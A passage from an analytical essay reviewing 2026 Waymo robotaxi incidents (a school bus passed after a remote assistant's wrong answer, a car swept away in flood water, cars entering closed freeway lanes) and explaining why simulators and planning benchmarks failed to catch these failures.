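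On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives the federal accident investigator's preliminary findings, reports that the car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

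Here the human remote assistant failed to interpret the situation correctly. The software had stopped and, because it was uncertain, requested help, as it should. None of the benchmarks discussed so far includes a remote assistant, so none could have tested this part of the system.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. The agency had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which cites the agency's filing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

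The rate of incidents could have fallen after the fix even though a majority of them came later. The software with the original fault was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was much longer and the fleet was growing. But the problem clearly did not end with the recall, as Koopman had already pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

### A flooded road

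On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road in San Antonio where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

By Waymo's account, the car detected the water and classed it as possibly too deep, but then made the wrong decision. On faster roads, the software slowed the car for such water when it should have stopped it.

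The word "potentially" matters, though, because a car's sensors can register the surface of the water without measuring its depth, so the planner had to act on a probability. Slowing down is a reasonable response to many uncertain hazards, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian, because it gives the car more time to react. It helps little when the hazard is the road itself and the car keeps moving towards it.

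If a simulator supplied the water's exact depth, the planner would not have to estimate it and could pass by learning never to enter water above a certain level. A better test would give the planner the same uncertain reading that the real car had. Waymo had the means to build such a test, since it had shown a flooded street in its new simulator two months earlier. It is not clear from the recall report whether Waymo had tested this response on a fast road.

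Waymo also had no software fix ready. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding, and it was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. These restrictions probably make passengers safer, but they improve the fleet's record without changing how well the cars drive.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures are the hardest to classify, because Waymo gave two possible causes. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars near San Francisco drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes under construction.

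According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the April cars did not recognise the signs. For the May cars, Waymo blamed software that prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of the roadworks, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Wrong priorities would be a failure of decision-making. If the software failed to recognise the roadworks, it could have missed the cones or detected them without understanding what a row of them meant.

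Engineers can separate these causes by replaying the recorded sensor data, giving the planner a correct description of the closed lane, and checking whether it still steers the car into that lane. Lambertenghi and colleagues did much the same with their small car. Waymo may well have run such a test, but it didn't state in its report which cause applied to which car.

The InterPlan benchmark includes roadworks and gives the planner the exact state of the scene. It could therefore reveal that a planner ranks a construction zone below other hazards, but not that a driving system would fail to detect the zone. Maps don't help much either, because they are out of date wherever a road is temporarily closed.

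Seven human drivers would also rarely make the same mistake on the same day. Every Waymo car runs the same software, so if one can't handle a situation, the next one to arrive probably can't either. An average crash rate can look excellent for years without revealing the risk that many cars will fail in the same way.

Waymo updated its software in June and returned to the freeways. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred it from freeways again. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a fix.

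Days after the ban, Waymo filed two recalls. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand.

In August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that its newer vision-language models help the car understand. Simulators that represent a scene as a list of objects would not have revealed that this was still a weak point. Waymax, for example, represents an officer directing traffic as a pedestrian with a position, heading, velocity and size, and does not record a raised hand.
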